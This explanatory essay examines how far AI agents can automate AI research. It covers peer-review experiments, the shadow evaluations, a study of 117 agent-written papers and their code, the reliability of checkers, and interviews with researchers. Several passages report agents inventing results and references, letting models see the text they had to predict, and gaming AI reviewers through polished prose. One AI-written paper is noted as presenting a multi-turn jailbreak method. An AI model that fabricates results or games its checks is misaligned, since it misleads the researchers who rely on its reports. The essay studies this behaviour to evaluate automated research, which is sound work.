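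A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, and its standards are lower. This one accepted 70% of submissions, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32%. The workshop's focus on negative results also helped the successful paper, which reported one. Lu and colleagues did their own review of the three papers and judged that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. Their judgment is credible because they had reason to be generous.

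### Testing the automated reviewer

Human experts can't read everything such a system writes, so the team built an automated reviewer. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reviews each paper five times under NeurIPS's guidelines, then combines the reviews into a decision, as an area chair would. The team compared the automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's. For a human benchmark, the team scored one committee in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment against the other, whose decisions it treated as correct.

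On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, the automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as the human committee. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the accepted papers that a judge accepts and the rejected papers that it rejects. Tossing a coin would give 50%. But the two judges made opposite kinds of mistake:

| | Automated reviewer | Human committee |
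|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers that it also accepted | 83% | 48% |
| Rejected papers that it also rejected | 48% | 83% |

This difference matters for sorting the output of an AI system, most of which is likely to be poor. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and 10 of them deserve acceptance. At these rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the bad ones, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. The human committee would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones, so 24% of its accepted papers would be good.

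Yamada and colleagues could have made their automated reviewer stricter. In one of their tests, telling the model to reject papers when unsure cut the share of bad papers it accepted from 45% to 18%, but raised the share of good papers it rejected from 15% to 41%. With its standard instructions, the reviewer rejected all three workshop submissions. After the team adjusted it to a workshop's standards, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. This is weak evidence that it agrees with human reviewers, because picking one of the three papers at random would have matched their choice a third of the time.

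Lu and colleagues also used this reviewer to score papers written with models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that papers from newer models scored higher. The trend is plausible, but the reviewer reads only the manuscript, so the higher scores may partly reflect newer models' better prose.

### Zochi's conference paper

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a harder test when ACL (2025), the leading conference on language processing, accepted its paper for the main programme. The conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for that programme, or about 20%. According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, the final score placed the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions. The paper is the clearest case here of largely automated work meeting the publishable-novelty criterion.

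The paper presents a method for jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. Intology gave Zochi only the general subject. Intology says Zochi chose to study attacks spread over several turns of conversation, devised and tested the method, and wrote the text. People made the figures, formatted citations, corrected minor errors, checked all the results and code, and wrote the replies to reviewers.

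The checking was probably the most important of these contributions. A study of 117 papers, discussed below, found that agents often report results that their own code doesn't support. A person who checks everything can stop such a paper before a reviewer sees it. The replies may also have helped, since reviewers often raise their scores after hearing from the authors. The subject suited an automated system too, because a jailbreaking method has an obvious metric, the share of attacks that succeed, so Zochi could tell whether its method was improving.

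### What one acceptance can prove

One success in three submissions is weak evidence of how often a system would succeed. Let *p* be the chance that reviewers accept any one of its papers. The chance of at least one acceptance in three is

1 − (1 − p)^3,

which is 2.5% when *p* is 0.84%. The chance of at most one acceptance is

(1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2,

which is 2.5% when *p* is 90.6%. By the usual statistical standard, The AI Scientist's result is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 91%. It doesn't even show that the system did worse than the workshop's human authors. Three papers with a 70% chance each would bring one acceptance or none 22% of the time. Zochi's single acceptance is compatible with any rate above 2.5%.

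These ranges assume that developers report every submission. Suppose reviewers would accept one in ten of a system's papers. If its developer submits ten, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the developer then reported only the acceptance, the system would appear very capable. Even with a 2% chance per paper, 100 submissions would have an 87% chance of producing at least one acceptance. An earlier version of The AI Scientist wrote papers for about $10 to $15 each, so 100 would cost about $1,000 to $1,500.

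Sakana AI and Intology both disclosed how many papers they submitted. But Sakana AI's team chose its three from a larger pool, and Intology says it submitted this paper because it considered the work valuable enough. The acceptances therefore reflect both the systems' work and people's choices about what to submit.

Repeated attempts help less when they share a weakness. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark of 75 data science competitions on which an older OpenAI model reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts. Given eight attempts at each competition, it reached that standard at least once in 34.1% of the competitions. Eight independent attempts with the same average chance of success would have given 77%. The model mostly kept failing at the same competitions, and ten papers about one question would probably fail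 together in a similar way.

Researchers can avoid hiding failures by announcing their plans in advance. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a project whose researchers registered five runs of a research agent and promised to report every one. They departed from the plan by counting a pilot run whose result was already known and by stopping one run early, but they disclosed this. Only AI models reviewed the five papers, so the project demonstrates a good way to count failures but provides no evidence of what experts would accept.

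### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a stricter test than blind peer review, which is inconsistent and lets developers hide rejections. In their "shadow evaluation," they gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same problem. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* credits the idea to some of the study's co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute.

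The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "personas", such as a tendency to be cheerful or cautious, by changing the model's parameters. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect the drop in accuracy without knowing the correct answers and ignore harmless changes in the data.

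The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for computer chips and full web access. Each could also ask a copy of the model to act as a referee, and could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable final draft.

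The authors of the original papers rejected both results:

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Neither reviewer scored anything higher than originality, so a lack of novelty was not the main failing. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its approach new but its choice of experiments "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, thought its proposed alarm largely repeated earlier work. But he gave his lowest score for quality, because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

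Other evidence suggests that novelty isn't the hardest part for AI. A survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describes a 2024 experiment in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, without knowing which were which. The AI had an advantage, because it generated many ideas and submitted a selection, while each person contributed one. The same survey cites a benchmark in which innovation ratings for agents' methods had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the methods worked. An idea can therefore look original to a reviewer without being more likely to improve a model.

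The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, but none did. Both reviewers also found some minor results interesting. One was that training a model on the style of misaligned answers, without their harmful content, did not make it behave badly in general.

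### How the agents went wrong

Of the five recurring failures Kirgis and colleagues identify, the most basic was poor judgement of what a publishable paper requires. Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent, for example, chose its five main traits by hand and measured them partly by counting words typical of each trait. Because it had trained the model on text full of such words, the measure could rise without any deeper change in the model.

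The agents also gave up on ideas too early and rarely went back to them. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both began with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas on thin evidence left them with their weakest ones. Some agents working towards a fixed metric made similar mistakes but could still improve their score with a wrong strategy, whereas here it led to a paper that nobody wanted.

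The agents' own AI referee never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking their work. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Kirgis and colleagues see this as a failure of creative problem-solving, though some of their co-authors blame faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early belief.

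The two remaining failures were poor use of resources and neglect of instructions. Each agent spent less than half its $3,000, even though it could check its spending at any time and its paper still didn't meet its own standard. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Only one agent used the best reviewing tool, which the team had already paid for.

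Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' code and logs and found no significant metric gaming. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

### How much weight the two rejections can bear

A weakness in the software that ran the agents might explain these results, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to repeat the experiment on tables. This agent clearly improved on the earlier ones by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left for a convincing test or for writing. It too made no new contribution, and most of the earlier failures recurred.

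The study covers only two questions, both of which required experimental papers at the level of a top conference. The AI might have done better on more routine research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. One of them, Africa, complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which a blind reviewer could not have said. The lead authors are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted its results.

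These biases probably didn't decide the outcome. The AI referees had no rival paper to defend, and the agents' own referee never accepted either draft, although it may reject everything. The team published the reviews and most of the other records so others can check its reading of them. Its twelve surveyed collaborators, whose views varied, had given the agents a median chance of 30% of earning at least a weak acceptance, so failure was expected but far from certain.

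The comparison with people is less clear because the original authors took months, and nobody gave a human researcher the same question for six days. More time alone would probably not have helped the agents, which left much of their budget unused, but a person might not have written an acceptable paper in a week either. The team also could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The study is good evidence about Opus 4.8 and some evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, but later models could do better.

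### A hundred and seventeen papers and their code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Cornell University, 2026) covers many more papers in less depth. The team gave three agents 13 computer science topics and had each agent write three papers on every topic. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and revised the text. The 117 papers cost about $1,000, or $9 each.

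Jiang and Ng's Stanford Agentic Reviewer first scored the manuscripts on ICLR's 0–10 scale. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs, and two of the study's authors inspected each one for errors and invented results.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
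| Papers that don't match their code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the experimental plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Judged by the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers seemed close to human standards, with an average score between those of rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) ICLR papers. But the scoring tool put those two groups only 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart. All three agents scored lower once reviewers could see the code.

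The agents failed in different ways. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but often reported results it had never obtained. Codex reported its results much more honestly, but many of its papers were small pilot studies with too little evidence to be interesting. Claude Code was the most ambitious but occasionally invented numbers when an experiment failed. Giving Codex faster chips did not help, and its average score on the topics that needed them fell slightly.

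Someone who reads only the manuscript will miss many of these problems. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Claude Code based its results on unverified synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. Similarly, when an early version of The AI Scientist was asked to improve a small language model, it often gave the model access to part of the text it was supposed to predict, which made the predictions look excellent. Conference reviewers seldom rerun an author's code, so they could accept a paper with this kind of fault.

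Zhang, Wang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. Each agent failed in all 39 of its attempts, which would happen less than 2.5% of the time if its true success rate were above about 9%. This limits the success rate much more tightly than three workshop submissions could. However, the judging was weaker than in the shadow evaluations, because AI models gave the scores and the human inspectors mainly checked whether results and references were genuine, leaving novelty to the AI reviewers.

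A low success rate would matter less if someone could pick out the successes. At $9 per paper, an agent that wrote one acceptable paper in 50 would produce it for $450, far less than a doctoral student costs. But to find that paper, an expert would have to read all 50 and check their code, or someone would have to trust an automated reviewer that can hardly tell accepted papers from rejected ones.

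### Results from October 2026

All three agents in the Cornell study used models that their developers have since replaced. *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) tested agents more recently and gave them more help. Scientists proposed follow-ups to their own published papers, choosing studies that nobody had yet published and that they thought would merit publication. They also wrote down the conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet, which makes it harder for graders to favour their own preferred approach afterwards. The agents received the proposal along with the original paper, code and data.

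The agents readily produced work that looked like a follow-up paper, but none of it met the scientist's conditions. An expert had already given them a question worth asking. They still failed later, when deciding which experiments to run and what would count as an answer, and a better supply of research ideas would not fix that.

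## Which criterion is easier to check automatically?

Model improvement is easier to check automatically, provided that results on small models predict results on the next large one well enough. A program can measure whether the engineer's cookie-notice filter lowers a small model's loss, and a second measurement will usually give a similar result. No program can yet tell reliably whether the student's paper deserves publication.

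A checker is whatever scores a piece of research. The table compares two checkers, an internal metric measured in a proxy experiment and a panel of conference reviewers. A checker is reliable if repeating the check gives much the same score, and valid if the score tracks what one cares about.

| | Internal metric in a proxy experiment | Panel of conference reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per check | About $3 to $600 of chip time | Nine to twelve hours of experts' time |
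| Delay | Minutes to two days | Several months |
| Reliability | High for large gains; small gains need repeated runs | Low; two committees disagree on about a quarter of papers |
| Validity | Good for small models, uncertain for the next large one | Fair at spotting weak papers, poor at picking out influential ones |
| Resistance to gaming | Low, unless the developer locks the scoring program and hides the test data | Moderate; reviewers look for flaws but seldom run the code |
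| Access for outsiders | None to a company's private scores | Anyone can read accepted papers, and some conferences publish their reviews |

At $2 per chip-hour, the chip costs range from the cost of one Prime Intellect speedrun trial to that of one Hugging Face ablation. Conferences don't pay their reviewers, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) values experts' time at $119 an hour. At that rate, three reviews of three hours each would cost about $1,100. The supply of experts is also limited. In 2025, NeurIPS needed 20,518 reviewers for its main track.

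### Many rough tests or a few careful ones

A cheap checker can be more useful than an accurate one, because a research group can apply it to far more candidates. Suppose a group scores *N* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Express score and true quality in standard deviations from the average, let both follow a normal distribution, and let *r* be the correlation between them. A candidate with a score of 2 then has an expected true quality of only 2*r*, because part of a high score is usually luck. For the winner,

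expected true quality = r × M(N),

where *M*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for ten draws and 3.85 for 10,000.

For reviewers, *r* follows from how well they agree. Take the correlation of 0.41 between two reviewers that Jiang and Ng reported. If each score again combines a shared quality with independent error, quality accounts for 41% of the variance in one score and error for 59%. Averaging three scores cuts the error variance to a third, so quality's share rises to

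0.41 / (0.41 + 0.59/3) ≈ 0.68.

The correlation is the square root of this share, so *r* is about 0.82. If the panel picks the paper it rates highest out of ten, that paper's expected quality is 0.82 × 1.54, or about 1.3 standard deviations above average.

Now assume that a metric tracks its target much less closely, with an *r* of 0.6, but that a company can test 10,000 candidates. The winner's expected quality is 0.6 × 3.85, or about 2.3. The 0.6 is an assumption, but 10,000 trials is realistic, since Prime Intellect's agents ran about that many for roughly $28,000 of chip time. Having three reviewers read each of 10,000 papers would take a total of about 45 working years.

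The metric measures quality by how much a change improves the next model, while the panel judges it by merit that other reviewers would also recognise. The calculation shows how far each checker can raise quality by its own standard, so a change scoring 2.3 on the metric's scale doesn't mean that it is better research than a paper scoring 1.3 on the panel's.

Either value of *r* could be too high. The correlation between reviewers is below 0.41 when they work alone. Arbuzov and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.15 before discussion, which would lower the panel's *r* to 0.59 and its gain to about 0.9. Reviewers may also share a mistake, and measuring their agreement would not detect it.

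Optimising hard against the metric can itself lower *r*. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring program that adds five standard deviations to its score and nothing to its quality. A group that tests ten candidates will almost never encounter one. A group that tests 10,000 will encounter about ten, and one of them will almost certainly win. Because the winner is the top scorer among those ten, its expected quality is 0.6 × 1.54, or about 0.9, no more than the group would have gained by testing ten candidates that didn't exploit the flaw. An expert who inspected the candidates in order of score would reach one that doesn't exploit the flaw after about ten, which is far less work than inspecting them all.

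Real searches don't draw candidates independently. Agents often propose similar changes, so 10,000 trials are worth fewer than 10,000 independent draws. But agents also learn from earlier results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a search that built on earlier successes did clearly better than taking the best of the same number of separately proposed ideas.

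### What a quick score makes possible

An agent can use a quick score while it works. *TasteVal* gives some idea of how much this helps. In its eight tasks, an AI model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. Scoring a result typically takes under ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computation each model and the best of at least two human experts need to reach the same result. The expert needed 2.3 times as much as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

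They then repeated four of the tasks without telling the models how the results would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the weaker Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, chance could explain these drops. The human experts also still had access to the score, which made the comparison unfair to the models. Still, the models kept about half their efficiency because they built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and those results often predicted the real score badly.

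A company can also use the score as a training signal. Reinforcement learning takes thousands of scored attempts, so the checker must be fast and inexpensive to run. Si and colleagues tried this with a model that proposed research ideas. A program turned each idea into code, ran the experiment and returned the result as the reward. The average idea improved, but the best ideas did not. The model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out, probably because an ambitious idea that usually fails gets a lower average reward than a modest one that always runs.

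The same scores worked better when used to guide a search without training the model that proposed the ideas. On one task, the search raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student solution in a Stanford course that set the same task reached 68.8%. On the other task, the search cut a small model's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

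Even these well-defined tasks needed a careful checker. During early development, models several times changed the network so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict. The team fixed this by making the evaluation program reveal only one token at a time.

### The objection that only the proxies are easy

None of these scores directly measures whether a change improves a company's next model. Measuring that would require a second full training run without the change. Even if the engineer could test her filter at full size, a run like Beam's takes about eight weeks with reinforcement learning, so she would get about six results a year, compared with about two for the student from conferences.

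The small tests are also an imperfect guide, as the new optimizers' shrinking advantage showed. A fast metric can measure the wrong thing, as users' approval of the GPT-4o update did.

But a company can find out how good its proxies are. It can test twenty changes on both small and medium-sized models, see how well the small-model results predict the medium-model ones, and drop a proxy that predicts badly. The finished model is a further check on the whole recipe, as when Beam's final loss matched the forecast. Conferences have no check as good. They can wait several years and count citations, but among the papers accepted in 2014, those with higher scores didn't collect more citations. A company can therefore measure its *r*, at least up to the model sizes it can test, while a conference can only infer one from how well its reviewers agree.

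Model improvement is easiest to check automatically when it is measured by loss or speed. It is harder to check when the goal is a model's honesty or manner, which nobody can yet reduce to a reliable number, and research that starts without a metric can't be checked this way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving well-specified scores. If most of it is open-ended, easily computed proxies will help with only a small part of the work.

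### Choosing what to try

Checking a result is a different task from choosing which experiment to run. If a test takes five minutes, an agent hardly has to choose, because it can try everything and discard the 97% that fail, but the choice matters much more when each test takes days.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict which of an agent's candidate solutions was most worth running. This modestly raised the agent's average score on a set of machine learning tasks, from 0.684 to 0.711 with prediction alone and to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilot experiments first.

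Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, measured this kind of foresight. They had AI models propose 288 changes to machine learning programs, tested the changes, and asked five models to predict the results from the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared 49% of their variance with the outcomes. By the formula above, the idea it ranked highest would on average bring √0.49, or 70%, of the gain of the best idea. The weakest model's top choice would bring 36%. The task was probably easier than a researcher's real choice among ideas that are all meant to help, because the team had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse.

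These studies show that a metric can also be used to check the choice of experiment. A company can record a model's prediction, run the experiment and compare the prediction with the result. It can then use thousands of these records to train a better predictor.

The choice of problem has no such test, and *TasteVal* leaves it out. Researchers who study it mostly measure agreement with people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. The team estimated that the researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time, but only after a lot of work to find cases on which people could agree. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed just 53% of the time. Discussing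 them and dropping low-confidence judgements raised this to 68%, and the team then kept only pairs with a wide gap in scores.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) judges proposals against the research that people went on to publish. This avoids asking experts for their opinions, but an AI agent would get no credit for a good idea that everybody else had missed. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, agents were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches its researchers chose.

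### Can research judgement have a checker of its own?

Research judgement includes choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and knowing when to abandon a dead end. Anthropic tested part of this using sessions from January to March 2026 in which one of its researchers and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

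Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance could move either figure by about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately chose moments at which the researcher had made a poor choice, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these rates are typical of poor and strong decisions, about two thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be poor for a model to win more than half of all comparisons, and no competent researcher is wrong that often.

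Another weakness is that the judge came from the same family as the models it was judging, although the 20% figure shows that it didn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions. More seriously, nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had information about where the researcher's choice led but had to predict where the alternative would have led. A company could fix this by restarting some sessions from the same moment, following each suggestion and comparing how long the investigation took. This would replace the judge's opinion with a measurement, at least for problems with a recognisable solution, such as stopping a crash.

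### AI reviewers as a training signal

Kong and colleagues describe an automated system, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If three people each spent three hours reviewing every paper, the reviews would take 900 hours in total. If an AI reviewer could do this work well, a developer could also use its scores to train better automated researchers.

Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because the agents' own AI referee rejected every draft of their two weak papers. But a referee that rejected everything would have done just as well. Another AI reviewer, Jiang and Ng's tool, recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave its praise too much weight.

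Strictness matters less for training than whether a reviewer ranks good work above bad, and AI reviewers have some ability to do that. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 submissions that each had at least one human and one AI review. In a pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the AI reviews' average score would be higher for the accepted paper about 71% of the time, compared with 82% for the human reviews and 50% for a reviewer that rejected everything indiscriminately.

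How closely AI review scores match human scores depends heavily on the model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found, in a test on 50 ICLR papers, a correlation of 0.62 between one AI model's scores and the average human score, and roughly zero for another model.

A more serious problem is that AI reviewers respond to things other than the research. Baumann and colleagues had a language model use AI reviews of 60 papers to rewrite their text without changing the science. One rewrite raised the AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Jiang and Ng's tool, a different reviewer, put accepted and rejected papers only 0.25 points apart in the Cornell study, so a 0.45-point gain could matter more than the difference between a good paper and a bad one. In the same research, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with people's, so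 they evidently share preferences that human reviewers don't.

In training, a model would get thousands of chances to discover an AI reviewer's preferences, and polishing prose is much easier than improving an experiment. Adding more AI reviewers wouldn't help much if they all liked the same things. A developer could make gaming harder by giving the reviewer the code and rerunning the experiments, which would catch invented results but wouldn't show whether the research question was worth asking.

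### Mathematics

Mathematics shows that a result can be both highly original and easy to check. When a problem has been famous for decades and is still open, mathematicians already agree that it matters, and a solution is new. A computer can check whether the solution is correct if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Reviewing an AI paper is harder because its novelty, correctness and importance are all difficult to judge.

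The Jacobian conjecture shows that a result can be hard to find but easy to check. It held that if a set of polynomials turns one list of numbers into another, and a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another set of polynomials can always reverse the process. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample, which mathematicians had failed to do since the problem appeared in 1939. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that other people had verified it by the next morning. To check such a counterexample, one computes the determinant and confirms that two different inputs give the same output, which means no formula can recover the input.

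In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude agents had begun writing on 7 August. The proof follows Andrew Wiles's argument from the 1990s, so the mathematics wasn't new, but it runs to about 13 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. But proof checkers can have bugs. That same month the security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), described a flaw in Lean, since fixed, that let a few invalid lines pass as a proof of the theorem. Anthropic had also run its proof through two independent checkers, so a bug in one program is much less likely to have hidden an error. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

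Few problems in AI research are both important and easy to check automatically. Halving the computation needed to train a frontier model would clearly matter, but measuring the improvement would require an expensive training run. For other questions, such as whether a model has a stable personality, there is no agreed test.

Mathematicians also invent definitions and theories, which are much harder to judge than solutions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century in an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos. The student's training method is similarly hard to judge. Even if a proof checker confirmed every line of the mathematical argument behind it, reviewers would still have to decide whether the argument explains anything important about how models learn.

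## What do company and university researchers forecast, and what success do they mean?

Most researchers at frontier companies see a clear path to automating AI research, while university researchers are more divided. This contrast comes from a small set of interviews, with exceptions on both sides. Researchers who name dates often predict different things, from an agent that raises a benchmark score to a machine that could do a researcher's whole job.

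### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed about automating AI research, and 25 agreed. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral researcher and five doctoral students. Three worked at other companies and two at non-profits.

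The researchers largely agreed about how automation would begin. Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI systems become excellent programmers, then take over parts of research projects, and eventually run whole projects alone. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

The researchers disagreed about the obstacles. Most of the company researchers thought steady improvements to existing systems would be enough. The academics' views varied much more, and several named obstacles that they thought only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Former company researchers were split.

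With groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap. Suppose, for illustration, that six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. If affiliation made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about 12% of the time.

The way the answers were sorted may also have widened the gap. Field and colleagues had Claude read each anonymised transcript and assign the participant's view to a category. The one prompt they published, which was for a different question, included the type of organisation the participant worked for. If the prompt for this question did too, Claude may have read an academic's ambiguous answer as more sceptical than the same words from a company researcher. Field developed the study's themes alone, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed.

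The participants weren't a random sample either. Field and colleagues found seven of them through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They looked for people who disagreed with each other, but most of the academics they reached had already shown an interest in the subject. One participant doubted that most AI researchers think about it. The typical academic may therefore be more sceptical than those in the study, or have no considered view.

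### A vast search or a groundbreaking idea

One professor expected AI to improve models through "essentially a humongous search" over all the decisions that shape them, such as the settings for each stage of training. The professor thought that with enough computation, this search could take over what AI researchers do now, and said of doctoral students' work, "I don't see any obstacle to automating them." Karpathy's loop, released six months later, is a small version of this search. Anthropic's argument that most progress is incremental also fits the professor's view.

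A doctoral student at Stanford doubted that current language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas. The student said such ideas are "very difficult to evaluate" because nobody can tell in advance which will change the field. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. A model trained on past work tends to learn what is typical rather than exceptional.

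Yet the same student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pre-training models "within the next one or two years", or by autumn 2027. The student and the professor therefore hardly disagreed about improvements that a company can measure. The student's doubts were about research that changes the direction of the field, a standard well above the publishable-novelty criterion, since very few accepted papers meet it.

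The wording of the interviews didn't cause this difference, because Field and colleagues had told everyone that they meant AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". That definition is close to the model-improvement criterion and doesn't mention papers or new paradigms, so the student brought in the higher standard unprompted.

Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was validation, arguing that AI can already produce plenty of ideas but someone still has to pick out the good ones.

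Researchers with very different expectations proposed similar tests. One at a frontier company thought a model must be able to rank its own answers before it can improve itself. After that, the researcher said, human time would no longer limit progress. A more sceptical researcher, at another large technology company, said an intelligence explosion would seem more likely if models got better at evaluating research ideas, especially in areas whose papers they hadn't trained on. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would build ever better successors at an accelerating pace.

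### How the participants explained the divide

Company researchers said that they regularly discussed automated research at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics described a less welcoming atmosphere, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics feared losing funding. Academics also remember decades in which AI failed to deliver what its promoters had promised.

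A former company researcher attributed the difference to first-hand experience. People inside the companies had watched their models improve for years, and remembered earlier arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". If this explanation is right, outsiders should give company forecasts extra weight, because insiders have seen evidence that others haven't.

Participants at the companies also said that strong believers in rapid progress often leave universities for frontier companies. This selection effect gives less reason to trust company researchers' forecasts, because the companies would be full of optimists even if working there taught researchers nothing. Both explanations can be partly right, and a single round of interviews can't separate them. Someone would have to ask researchers for forecasts before they change jobs and again a few years later.

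The apparent divide between companies and universities may also partly reflect a difference between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies concentrate on products, and that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. Participants from Germany and the United Kingdom reported similar scepticism.

None of these explanations refers to different ideas of success. Field and colleagues didn't ask about these ideas, so participants may not have noticed that they were imagining different achievements.

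### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

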